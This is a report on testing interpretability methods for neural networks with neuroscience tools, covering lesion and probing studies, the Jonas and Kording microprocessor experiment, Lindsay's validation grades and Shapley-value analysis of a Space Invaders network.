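# Testing explanations of deep networks with the methods of cognitive neuroscience

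## What it means to study a network as if it were a brain

Deep neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples, and interpretability research is the attempt to find out how a trained network does what it does. Much of its method comes from cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce perception, memory and language. Interpretability researchers switch off parts of a network to see what it can no longer do. They look for units that respond to one sort of picture or word, and they train classifiers to read information out of the network's internal activity. At a workshop on artificial intelligence in New York in March 2023, speakers talked so much of "ablation" and "probing" that a visitor might have taken it for a neuroscience conference, according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*

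Researchers who study networks with neuroscience's methods also inherit that field's old problems. An explanation of a brain or a network can be clear and plausible but wrong, and researchers in both fields have proposed tests to detect such explanations. The proposals partly agree, but researchers have not settled on a single benchmark.

### Inside a network

A network consists of *units*, or artificial neurons, in successive layers; "deep" means that there are many layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The number that comes out is the unit's *activation*:

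activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f might be a function that turns negative sums into zero. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "The capital of France is", it first turns each word into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer's *attention heads* then carry information from one word's position to another's, and its blocks of ordinary units (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) transform the numbers at each position. After the last layer, the model outputs a score for every word in its vocabulary, and "Paris" has the highest.

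Nobody wrote a rule that leads to "Paris". Engineers chose the network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusted the weights until the predictions were good. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Anyone who has the model can then read every weight and activation, which no neuroscientist can do for a human brain. But for a large model, this complete and accurate record of the arithmetic runs to billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading it what the same network would do with "The capital of France used to be".

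Biologists have mapped all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and the connections between them, but the map alone was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recall in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Grace Lindsay (2022) argues that someone who studies a brain can blame gaps in an explanation on an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's state, but neither excuse applies to an artificial network. If a satisfying explanation of the network is still missing, then recording technology was never the only obstacle, and the tools of analysis may also be at fault.

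She hopes only for a description of how networks work that is shorter than a list of all their weights and activations, and that lets a scientist reason about the system and predict what it will do next. In this report, an *explanation* is a claim of this sort, and an *interpretability method* is any procedure that takes a network and returns an explanation.

### The shared toolbox

Most of the tools have one name in neuroscience and another in machine learning. Neuroscientists call damage to part of the brain a *lesion*. The machine learning equivalent is *ablation*, in which the researcher sets the activations of some units to zero, or to their average, and checks what the network can no longer do. If the model then fails to name countries' capitals, those units mattered to the task somehow. But damage in one place may impair many abilities at once, so neuroscientists give more weight to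 a *double dissociation*, in which damage to one part impairs recall of capitals but not, say, currencies, while damage to another part impairs recall of currencies but not capitals.

A *localizer* is a contrast between two sets of inputs that picks out the units that respond more to one set. Neuroscientists found a face area in the human brain by comparing responses to faces with responses to objects. For the language model, one could compare prompts about capitals with prompts about rivers. Researchers also chart what a single unit responds to, which is called its *selectivity*. Many units respond to several unrelated things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity and interpretability researchers call polysemanticity.

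*Decoding* in neuroscience is called *probing* in machine learning. The researcher trains a simple classifier or regression, the *probe*, to predict a property from the activations, such as whether the country in the prompt lies in Europe. If the probe also succeeds on prompts outside its training set, the activations contain information about that property.

*Representational similarity analysis* has the same name in both fields. The researcher measures how similar the patterns of activation are for every pair of inputs. The patterns for the prompts about France and Spain, for example, might be much more similar than those for France and Peru. The researcher can then compare the resulting table of similarities with one from another layer, another network or a brain, without matching individual units.

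A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a task, such as the few attention heads and MLP blocks that produce "Paris" from "France" and "capital". Researchers judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*, or how closely it reproduces what the full network does, which they usually measure while interfering with the network.

Another tool, the *interchange intervention*, is far easier to use on networks than on brains. It is a form of what the machine learning literature calls activation patching. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", saves one internal value, and substitutes it for the corresponding value while the model processes the prompt about France. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the value carried information that distinguishes Italy from France and that the answer depends on. Such a swap is often technically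 infeasible in a living brain, as He and colleagues note.

### Three levels of explanation

Two people can use all of these tools on the same network and still misunderstand each other, because "how does it work?" has more than one kind of answer. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of answer, which He and colleagues illustrate with a supermarket cash register. The *computational* level covers the problem the machine solves, which is addition. The *algorithmic* level covers the steps and the representation it uses, such as adding decimal numerals from the last digit and carrying any overflow. The *implementation* level covers the physical parts that perform the steps, such as metal wheels or silicon.

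Language models allow the same division. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), whose *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* uses the French capital as its running case, describe a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute: France, capital, Paris. The computational problem is to fill in the attribute when the other two are given. One candidate algorithm, in outline, raises the scores of all words that go with France, raises the scores of all words that go with capitals, combines the two and picks the word with the highest total. The implementation would be the particular MLP blocks and attention heads that do the raising and combining. (Their own scheme has four levels, with a layer of basic operations between the steps and the parts.)

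A network might also reach "Paris" by storing "capital of France" as a single entry and looking it up. Both algorithms would give the same answer to this prompt, so good behaviour at the top level does not show which algorithm the network uses at the middle level. Work from the bottom level can also leave the algorithm unknown. Vilas and colleagues complain that many interpretability studies locate a component that affects the behaviour and call it the mechanism without saying what operation it performs. The claim "these units matter for capitals", for example, identifies parts of the network but none of the steps in its algorithm.

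### Information that is present and information in use

A probe can decode information from a network's activations that the network does not use. For example, if a probe decodes "Europe" from a model's activations on the prompt "The capital of France is", this does not show that the model works out the continent as a step toward naming the city. The continent may be decodable because it correlates with so much else about France, and later layers may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between represented and used information one of five principles for sound inference about mechanisms.

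He and colleagues cite evidence from both fields. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise what they see. Language models encode grammatical properties that their task does not require, and a probe's accuracy in detecting a property is not a reliable guide to how much that property affects the model's behaviour. He and colleagues also quote the neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas, who wrote that "decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation".

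Activations can also affect a network's answer even when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) probed and patched the activations at the positions of the objects in image-processing transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping these activations flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes recovered the count with high accuracy, but swapping the activations no longer affected the answer, so anyone relying on probes alone would have located the counting in the wrong layer.

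To show that a network uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to intervene on the network. One method is *amnesic probing*, in which the researcher trains a probe, removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction the probe relies on, and checks whether the network's behaviour suffers. If it does, the information probably mattered, provided the removal took out nothing else. Unchanged behaviour is only weak evidence that the information was unused because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer by another path.

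An experiment close to the running example provides better evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested a model on prompts that mention a city such as Dallas, where the right answer is the capital of its state, Austin. The researchers picked one unit that seemed to serve for "say a capital" and steered its activation across a range of strengths. In most of the examples, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, from "Austin" to "Texas". This shows that the unit matters, but the kind of error is more informative. The model named the state, as one would expect if it still had the state and had lost the step from state to capital. If the unit were only needed for the model to work in general, steering it should have produced all sorts of errors.

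Hu and colleagues treat the step from *causal relevance* (changing the part changes the behaviour) to *causal role* (what the part does) as a separate inference. They advise stating the supposed operation beforehand and working out which quantities should change under the intervention and which should stay the same.

### Two kinds of benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of tests that produces a score. Researchers who combine neuroscience and machine learning use the word for two quite different things.

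The better-known benchmarks score networks as candidate models of the brain, based on how much they resemble it. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) built *Brain-Score*, a composite of neural and behavioural tests, to rank networks by how similar they are to the brain's mechanisms for recognising objects. The Transmitter reports that the Brain-Score website has since ranked more than 200 vision models, as well as language models.

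Other benchmarks, which need not involve the brain, score whether an explanation of a network is right or whether a method tends to produce right ones. Barez and colleagues list several, including MIB, which provides standard tasks for checking whether methods have correctly identified circuits and internal variables, and RAVEL, which uses interchange interventions to check whether a method has located a given concept. This report focuses on benchmarks for explanations and on the looser protocols and controls that serve the same purpose.

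How closely a network resembles a brain is a separate question from how well researchers can explain the network. The two are easy to confuse because both may involve the same networks, the same neuroscientists and even the same similarity measures. A network could match recordings from a monkey's visual cortex very well even if every published account of its inner workings were false, and a researcher could perfectly explain a network that works like no brain at all. Lindsay similarly argues that a good method of analysis should work on two animals that solve a task by different mechanisms, and should show that the mechanisms differ.

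### No answer key

Explanations of a trained network are hard to score because there is usually no *ground truth* to check them against. Ground truth is knowledge of how a system works that does not depend on the method being tested. A network's weights come from a training procedure, so there is no design document or engineer to consult about how the model gets from "France" to "Paris".

Barez and colleagues find that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether they seem intuitively plausible instead of testing them rigorously. Intuition is a poor test because, as the philosopher Carl Craver writes in a passage that Lindsay quotes, "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". Lindsay thinks the problem is worse for high-dimensional systems, which are hard to understand and easy to find stories in. One data set will support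 many analyses, each giving a different account of how the system works. People also expect a good explanation to look a certain way, and a neat wrong answer can please them more than an awkward right one.

Lindsay's remedy is to test the explanation in a new experiment. Suppose a method yields the claim that a certain group of units encodes the country named in the prompt. Swapping that group's activations between prompts about France and Italy should then change "Paris" to "Rome" and leave alone whatever does not depend on the country. If these predictions fail, the method produced only a narrative. If they hold, the explanation has survived one test, though a rival explanation might have predicted the same result.

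Lindsay even counts not knowing the right explanation beforehand as an advantage. An analyst who knows it may steer towards it without noticing, and tidy test cases favour methods that find the simple mechanisms people already expect. The argument has force, but when a method's prediction fails in a system nobody understands, the failure is hard to diagnose because it is unclear what the right explanation would have been. The alternative is to try the methods on a system people already understand. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this with a simulated microprocessor, and Lindsay cites their study among the reasons for concern about her field's tools.

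## Testing the methods on systems that can be fully inspected

Biologists considered trying their methods on a machine well before anyone tried them on a microprocessor. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Yuri Lazebnik (2002), who studied cell death, recalled a school mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem that already has a solution. He chose a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components and imagined how biologists would try to repair it if they knew only that it should play music.

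They would buy a large supply of working radios, open them and sort the parts by colour and shape. Then they would take out one part at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, and note which damage stopped the music. One laboratory would find a long metal object that the radio seems unable to do without and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find a graphite object that some radios need instead, and the two would argue until somebody discovered a switch that determines which object matters. (The objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands, but nobody needs to work that out to run the experiments.)

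The biologists end up with a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. They can replace a part that is visibly burnt. But if the radio is silent because its tunable parts are badly set, the catalogue doesn't help them, because the fault doesn't change how the parts look or how they are connected. Lazebnik blamed this failure on biologists' lack of a formal, quantitative language like the one engineers use in circuit diagrams. But the radio was a satirical thought experiment, and Lazebnik analysed no data from it.

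### A processor with a known design

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a version of the experiment on a more complicated system, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this chip, and Atari's early game console used a nearly identical version. A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out the connections between the processor's 3,510 transistors, which act as electrical switches. The group's simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

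The chip's "behaviours" were three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover only the start-up of each one.

The processor provides ground truth because people designed it, and computer science students learn how such devices work. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, which an *instruction decoder* turns into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. Small stores called *registers* hold the numbers in current use, one byte each. If the instruction is to add the contents of two registers, the decoder switches on the *arithmetic logic unit*, which adds them and stores the result. The next instruction might copy that result to memory.

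Engineers can take this description down to the silicon. The arithmetic logic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of a few transistors each. A one-bit adder takes two bits, a and b, and a carry bit c from the column to the right:

sum = 1 if an odd number of a, b and c are 1, otherwise 0

new carry = 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1, otherwise 0

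The adder uses the same algorithm as the cash register in Marr's three levels, but in binary. A correct account of a transistor's role in the adder would include which bit it helps to compute. Jonas and Kording hoped that neuroscience's methods would lead them towards descriptions of this kind, in terms of registers, a decoder and an adder.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left the transistor permanently on. If the system then failed to draw the first frame of a game, they counted it as having lost the ability to run that game.

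| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 |
| One game lost | 186 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
| All three games lost | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

A researcher who knew nothing about computers would probably be most excited by the 186 transistors whose loss stopped only one game. If losing one of them stopped only Donkey Kong, the researcher might be tempted to call it a Donkey Kong transistor. A second transistor that only Space Invaders needs would complete a double dissociation.

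The conclusion would still be false, because the designers did not build any part of the chip for a particular game. The games are programs in memory, and the same circuits run all of them. A transistor in the adder helps to compute a sum or a carry whichever game is running. If Donkey Kong needs that result to be correct at some point during start-up, and the other two games happen not to, the lesion will stop only Donkey Kong. The finding therefore depends on which three games the researchers chose, and a fourth might also need the transistor. Jonas and Kording thought the pattern was unlikely to hold for other games.

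The lesion shows that Donkey Kong will not start with this transistor stuck on. This establishes the transistor's causal relevance, in the sense of Hu and colleagues, but not its causal role. The 1,565 transistors whose lesions had no effect are no easier to interpret. Jonas and Kording lesioned one transistor at a time, so if either of two transistors could do the same job alone, both would appear unnecessary.

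The choice of behaviours is partly to blame. A game uses many of the processor's functions at once, just as most laboratory tasks use many of the brain's. Jonas and Kording write that the lesions could have given more meaningful results if the chip had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step. They also wished they could simultaneously control the exact code the chip was running. Interpretability researchers can come closer to this with a language model by writing pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect, but they cannot be sure that such a pair isolates one operation inside the network.

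### Signals that resembled brain data

The other analyses left the chip intact. To measure selectivity, Jonas and Kording treated each change of a transistor from off to on as a "spike", the neuroscientist's word for a nerve cell's pulse. They plotted each transistor's recent spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some had a clear peak at one brightness. Yet none of the five transistors shown as examples in the paper is directly related to pixel brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game, since anything that changes from one stage to the next will correlate with the picture.

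In a sample of 64 of the chip's transistors, the firing of most pairs was almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting the patterns across all 64. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong overall coordination in real neurons, and they often take it as a clue to how the neurons interact. The chip produced very similar statistics from very simple interactions, so it is doubtful that these statistics reveal much about the interactions behind them.

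Averaging activity over whole regions of the chip was no more informative. Neuroscientists record such averages from brains, either as local electrical activity or as the blood-flow signal in a scanner. The chip's averages had rhythms that differed between regions, and the rhythms were weaker at higher frequencies, roughly as in brain recordings. These rhythms are by-products of the computation, so explaining the processor as a collection of coupled oscillators would be a mistake.

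Two analyses dealt with connectivity. One, which Jonas and Kording had published earlier, sorted the transistors around three registers into types by their wiring. It identified transistors that hold a digital state, others that mostly invert a signal, and a group that controls the traffic between the registers and a data bus. These groups reflect function, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and nobody could infer from the groups that the chip fetches, decodes and executes instructions in a cycle.

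The other analysis looked for influence between regions with *Granger causality*, a statistical test. Signal X "Granger-causes" signal Y if the past of both signals predicts Y's next value better than the past of Y alone. The analysis correctly found that the decoder affects the registers and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results. But for Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. A neuroscientist who got similarly mixed results from a brain would have no circuit diagram to check them against.

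Finally, Jonas and Kording recorded all 3,510 transistors at once and compressed the data by *non-negative matrix factorisation*. The method approximates a large table of activity, X, by the product of two smaller ones:

X ≈ WH, with no negative entries in W or H

One of the small tables holds the time course of a few underlying signals, and the other holds how much each transistor contributes to each signal. When the analysis used six signals, some matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another closely followed the line that switches the processor between reading from memory and writing to it. Both matches are correct, and the processor does use the clock and this line, but a reader learns almost nothing from the matches about how it processes information.

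This last case bears directly on probing. Knowing that the chip uses its clock and its read-write signal does not explain how it works, because a list of the variables in use leaves out the operations that connect them.

### Is a processor a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop before it was published, some people in the audience told him that they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others that he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Unlike a processor, a brain responds differently to the same situation on different occasions, has spare circuits that compensate for damage and rewires itself as it learns. A processor also runs any program it is given, whereas in the brain, Sejnowski said, "the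 software is the hardware".

Jonas and Kording accept that the chip differs from the brain, but reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of component, while the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. It is also small and deterministic, and an experimenter can manipulate any part of it. Lazebnik had answered a similar complaint about cells by pointing out that an approach that struggles with a simple system is unlikely to do better with a complex one.

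That deals with complexity but not with Sejnowski's point about software. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) used the chip study to ask whether examining the processor is the best way to infer the processes that govern behaviour. For the 6502 it fairly clearly is not, because the differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall are in the program, and examining the transistors alone could not have revealed them. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a unit that matters only for faces could be a real specialist, unlike a transistor that matters only for Donkey Kong. The chip can therefore show whether lesion studies report game-specific parts that do not exist, but not how often they would find specialised parts in a system that has them.

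The test had other limits. Jonas and Kording describe it as a check on the "naïve use" of standard techniques, most of them classics taught in courses, and they did not try to combine the results into a single account. They already knew how the chip worked, and they judged without a formal score that the results "stayed well short" of a satisfying understanding. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) cites both Lazebnik's essay and the chip study as evidence that the field needs a formal definition of its goal.

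Even so, the individual errors still matter. Defending the tuning curves, for instance, would require a reason to think that stages of a task produce misleading correlations in a chip but not in a network or a brain, and none of Sejnowski's differences provides one.

### Lindsay's procedure for trained networks

Lindsay proposed trained networks as a test system partly because they are more like brains than a processor is. Their units add up weighted inputs in parallel, and convolutional networks, which are often used for images, were partly modeled on cells in the cat's visual cortex. A network does not have to resemble a brain closely, as long as it produces data that meet the assumptions of the method under test.

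Some methods are poorly suited to artificial networks. Neuroscientists study how random variation in responses is shared between neurons, but most artificial networks have no random variation. An experimenter could add some, but the result would then depend on how they added it. Rhythms and local field potentials, which Jonas and Kording could at least imitate on the chip, are a poor fit for similar reasons. Lindsay's list of suitable tools includes dimensionality reduction, representational similarity analysis, graph-theoretic analysis of connections, and encoding models, a group that covers both tuning curves and decoders.

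Lindsay's standard for success is the test by new experiment, under the name *experimentally-validated understanding*. The researcher turns a method's result into a hypothesis, derives from it an experiment that nobody has yet run, usually a change to the network's activity, and checks the prediction. Lindsay grades each combination of method and network by how far the researcher gets:

- **Null.** The analysis produces nothing, or nothing that anyone can interpret.
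- **Interpretable but not actionable.** The result gives some intuition about the network but is too vague to suggest a particular experiment.
- **Actionable but not confirmed.** The result suggests a definite experiment, and the prediction fails.
- **Confirmed.** The experiment comes out as predicted.

The claim that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong reaches at least the third grade. It predicts that a fourth game will still start with that transistor lesioned, which is easy to test. The clock signal finding probably reaches only the second grade.

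Ranking a hypothesis that turned out false above a vague but harmless intuition makes sense if the aim is to find tools that advance research, since researchers at least learn from a failed prediction that they should look elsewhere. The ranking makes less sense for someone who must rely on a tool's results without a further experiment. They would do better with a method that often returns nothing than with one that regularly returns precise but false claims.

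Lindsay works through one case, a network that classifies images of handwritten digits with various kinds of visual noise added. The method is *demixed principal component analysis*, or demixed PCA. Ordinary PCA finds the directions in which a layer's activity varies most, whatever causes the variation. The demixed version uses what the experimenter knows about each image. In simplified form, it treats the activity as a sum:

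activity = overall average + digit part + noise part + interaction + remainder

The digit part for a 7 is the average activity for all 7s, whatever their noise, minus the overall average. The noise part is the same difference for each type of noise, and the interaction covers effects that depend on the combination of digit and noise. The method then looks for a few components that each vary mainly with one of these parts.

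If every component still mixes digit with noise, the outcome is null. If the components separate the two, the researcher can hypothesize that the layer keeps information about the digit and the noise in different subspaces (sets of directions). To test this, the researcher rebuilds the layer's activity without the noise components and runs the rest of the network on the result. If those components carry only noise, the network should now classify digits better, so an improvement would count as confirmation.

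The example also shows that the value of a test depends on how well the prediction follows from the hypothesis. The network learned to ignore noise, and its later layers may already ignore the noise components completely. Removing them would then change nothing, so the prediction would fail and demixed PCA would be marked "not confirmed" even though it described the layer accurately. An improvement would be only moderate evidence for the hypothesis unless the researcher also removed other components of similar size and found no improvement. It would also be little help in explaining how the network tells a 7 from a 1.

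Lindsay's paper includes a table that gives an outcome for each method on each network. Demixed PCA, for example, is marked "confirmed" for a convolutional network trained on digits and "not confirmed" for one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The entries illustrate what a finished programme might look like. The paper describes no experiments behind them, so the table is not evidence about any of these methods.

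In *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, Lindsay and Bau (2023) renewed the case for testing these methods on systems that can be fully inspected. They asked what such tests would reveal about networks, brains and the tools themselves, and emphasized the tools most.

### Known and unknown answers

Jonas and Kording want the correct explanation of a system to be known in advance so that they can tell whether a method has worked. Lindsay worries that this knowledge will influence the analyst.

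The chip study gives Lindsay some support. Jonas and Kording tried different numbers of signals in their matrix factorisation and chose six because that gave the most interpretable results. They compared those signals with 25 others whose purpose they already knew, and displayed matches that were particularly easy to interpret. They report these choices openly, and such choices are common practice. But someone who did not know that processors have clocks would have had no clock signal to compare with, and might not have recognised the component that matched it.

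Neuroscientists can make a related mistake with facts about the brain. Rubinov (2023) argues in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* that some analyses use circular reasoning to present existing knowledge as new discovery, and estimates that the problem has affected more than three thousand studies.

Knowing how the chip works makes an analysis more likely to succeed, but Jonas and Kording reported that their methods fell short even with this help. Their negative conclusion is therefore, if anything, safer than it would have been without it. A positive result on the same chip would have deserved more suspicion. The position is roughly reversed in a network that nobody understands. There, a surprising prediction that comes true is impressive because the analyst could not have known the answer in advance, while a failed prediction is hard to diagnose.

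Even with Lindsay's procedure, there is another reason to want known answers. An experiment can confirm the hypothesis that a method suggested without revealing what the method overlooked. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, illustrate this with a small network from an earlier study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). The network outputs two independent properties of its input. One is easy, because a weighted sum of the input values determines it. The other is hard and depends on how the values combine, as in "exactly one of these two is on".

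The network got both properties right on inputs it had never seen, but in its last internal layer the easy property accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in activity and the hard one for about 5 per cent. Since PCA ranks directions by variance, its top components clearly separated the inputs by the easy property but not by the hard one. Most units also responded to the easy property. Even the units that carried information about the hard property tended to respond more strongly to the easy one.

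Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn simple properties first, and what they learn first takes up more of the variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed. Variance therefore partly reflects the history of training and is a poor measure of how much a property matters to what the network does.

Suppose a researcher who did not know the network's task applied Lindsay's procedure to it. PCA would suggest that the layer represents the easy property. The researcher would correctly predict how altering the activity along that direction changes the corresponding output. The method would earn the top grade even though the explanation left out half of what the network does. Lampinen and colleagues note more generally that researchers usually choose the targets of their interventions with tools such as PCA, so the interventions miss what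 the tools miss. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the contribution of others, which makes the feature look like the whole mechanism.

As a remedy, Lampinen and colleagues favour describing the system's behaviour completely and asking which parts of it the identified features account for. This would work in the small network, because the second output would remain unexplained. A language model, however, has no short list of outputs to check. Researchers who know a network's task also know only what function it computes, not the steps it uses to compute it. To test explanations of those steps, they need networks with mechanisms that someone has deliberately built in.

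Lindsay's remaining argument is that hand-picked test cases favour the simple mechanisms people already expect. This applies to planted mechanisms as much as to textbook processors. A method could pass every test on such systems and still fail on a network that works in a way nobody has imagined. The two approaches catch different errors, so a method tested with only one of them has not been fully tested. Known systems seem the better place to begin, because a failure there is easier to interpret and takes less work to find.

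### Reporting the failures

Readers can judge a method only if they also know when it didn't help. If researchers try five analyses and publish only the one that gave a clear picture, readers will overrate that analysis and learn nothing about the other four. Lindsay calls on researchers to choose their methods and networks in advance and report every planned test, whatever the outcome. She suggests *pre-registration*, in which researchers publicly file their plan before they see the results.

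Pre-registration would suit the first stage of her procedure. The later stages are harder to plan in advance, because the experiment depends on a hypothesis that comes out of the analysis. A researcher could still register a second plan before running the experiment, stating the prediction and what would count as failure. Otherwise, after an inconclusive result, the researcher could easily decide that the hypothesis had never been definite enough to be actionable, which would move the tool from the third grade to the second.

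One test per cell would also be too few. In *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, a review of models of how the senses combine, Ghosh and Butler (2026) point out that networks may learn different solutions if they differ in architecture, training data, or even just their random starting weights. They advise modellers to report how often a network reproduces an effect and under what conditions. By the same reasoning, a cell in Lindsay's table should hold a proportion, such as "confirmed in 14 networks out of 20", rather than a single word.

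Since 2022, researchers have done parts of this work. Lampinen and colleagues describe experiments that tested several common analyses on networks with known tasks. Lindsay's team examined selectivity in an image network and, as The Transmitter reports, found that how a unit responds to an image does not necessarily reveal its role in classification. Each of these studies resembles one row of the table, but they lack the common grading scale and the advance commitment to publish every result. A 2024 paper by He and colleagues, with Lindsay among the senior authors, sorted the tools by Marr's levels but did not grade their performance. In November 2026, Ghosh and Butler mentioned that neural networks can be used to test whether existing experimental tools give meaningful insights, but the only study they cited for this was Jonas and Kording's, which tested the tools on a processor.

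## What lesions show and what they miss

Jonas and Kording lesioned their chip one transistor at a time, and most lesion studies of neural networks likewise test one unit, attention head or layer and restore it before going on to the next. Each test yields a difference between two scores:

effect of lesioning i = performance of the intact network − performance with i lesioned

A large, repeatable difference shows that part i is causally relevant, but not what causal role it plays. It also measures only the effect of losing i while every other part is intact, so i's contribution could be different if another part were missing too.

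A double dissociation is stronger evidence than a single lesion because it makes it unlikely that one task is simply harder than the other and so suffers first from any damage. But it still has this limit, because each lesion leaves the other site intact, so the pair cannot show how the sites interact. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) argue in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* that, strictly speaking, researchers can infer a region's true contribution only from all combinations of intact and damaged regions.

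### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and combined lesions in a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays Space Invaders. Nobody designed the network's layout. It evolved through an algorithm that mutated and recombined candidate networks and kept those that played best. Twelve input neurons receive a compressed version of two game frames, because a single frame would not show which way a laser shot is moving. Six output neurons each stand for one possible action.

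The network scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human, so it played poorly but had learned something. Its score fell to 175 when the researchers fed it noise instead of the game, and to 129 when they shuffled its weights.

They first removed each neuron in turn. Removing either of two input neurons, −1 and −9, did the most harm. Removing neuron 0 did little, and removing neuron 4 or neuron −5 even raised the score. Then they cut each connection in turn, and cutting the one from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. This is puzzling, because removing neuron 0 also removes all 11 of its connections, including that one. The weights were fixed throughout, so the network could not have relearned anything.

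The wiring explains the puzzle. Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Input neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. In the intact network, this inhibition keeps neuron 0 quiet, and the agent chooses other actions. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the agent freezes. Cutting only the connection from −4 to 0 does no harm, since the network was already suppressing that input. Cutting both connections restores the score because neuron 0 no longer has a strong input to suppress. Evolution could have removed the connection from −4, but it added the self-connection to cancel that input instead.

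Every single-lesion result here accurately describes what happened, but using the results to rank the parts by importance can be misleading. A second measurement can make that ranking look more reliable than it is. Fakhar and Hilgetag also recorded how much each single lesion changed the correlations among the neurons' activity. Lesions that changed the correlations more also lowered the score more, so the two measurements agreed, but the changes in correlation had no such relation to the ranking from combined lesions.

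### Averaging over combinations

For the combined lesions, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its members. Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the units in the set S are intact. Imagine restoring the units of a fully lesioned network one by one, in some order R, and let B(R) be the set of units restored before unit i. The Shapley value of i is its average gain over all n! orders of the n units:

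φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ over all R of [ v(B(R) ∪ {i}) − v(B(R)) ]

A unit that never affects performance gets a value of zero, and interchangeable units get equal values. The values of all units sum to the intact network's performance minus the fully lesioned network's performance.

There are too many possible orders of 51 connections to test them all, so researchers estimate the average from a sample. They draw a random order, test the network after each step, credit the change in score to the unit changed at that step, and repeat. Fakhar and Hilgetag drew 1,000 orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections. This produced about 70,000 combinations of lesions, and they scored each one over 16 games.

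An example with two units, i and j, shows how the method can disagree with single lesions. Suppose that performance is 1.0 in the intact network, 0.2 with i lesioned, 0.9 with j lesioned and 0.9 with both lesioned. The single-lesion effects are 0.8 for i and 0.1 for j. The Shapley values come from the two possible orders:

| Order of restoring | Gain from i | Gain from j |
|---|---|---|
| i, then j | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
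| j, then i | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 |
| Average | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The values sum to 0.1, which is 1.0 minus 0.9. On average, j is harmful, because it does serious damage when i is missing and helps only slightly when i is present. Lesioning j alone leaves i present, so j looks mildly useful.

Neuroscientists call this pattern the *Sprague effect*, after experiments on cats that James Sprague published in 1966. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs a cat's vision, and further damage to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the other side partly restores it. One theory is that the second lesion removes inhibition from a competing region. In the example, lesioning i lowers performance to 0.2, and lesioning j as well brings it back to 0.9. In the Space Invaders network, the self-connection of neuron 0 corresponds to i, and the connection from −4 corresponds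 to j.

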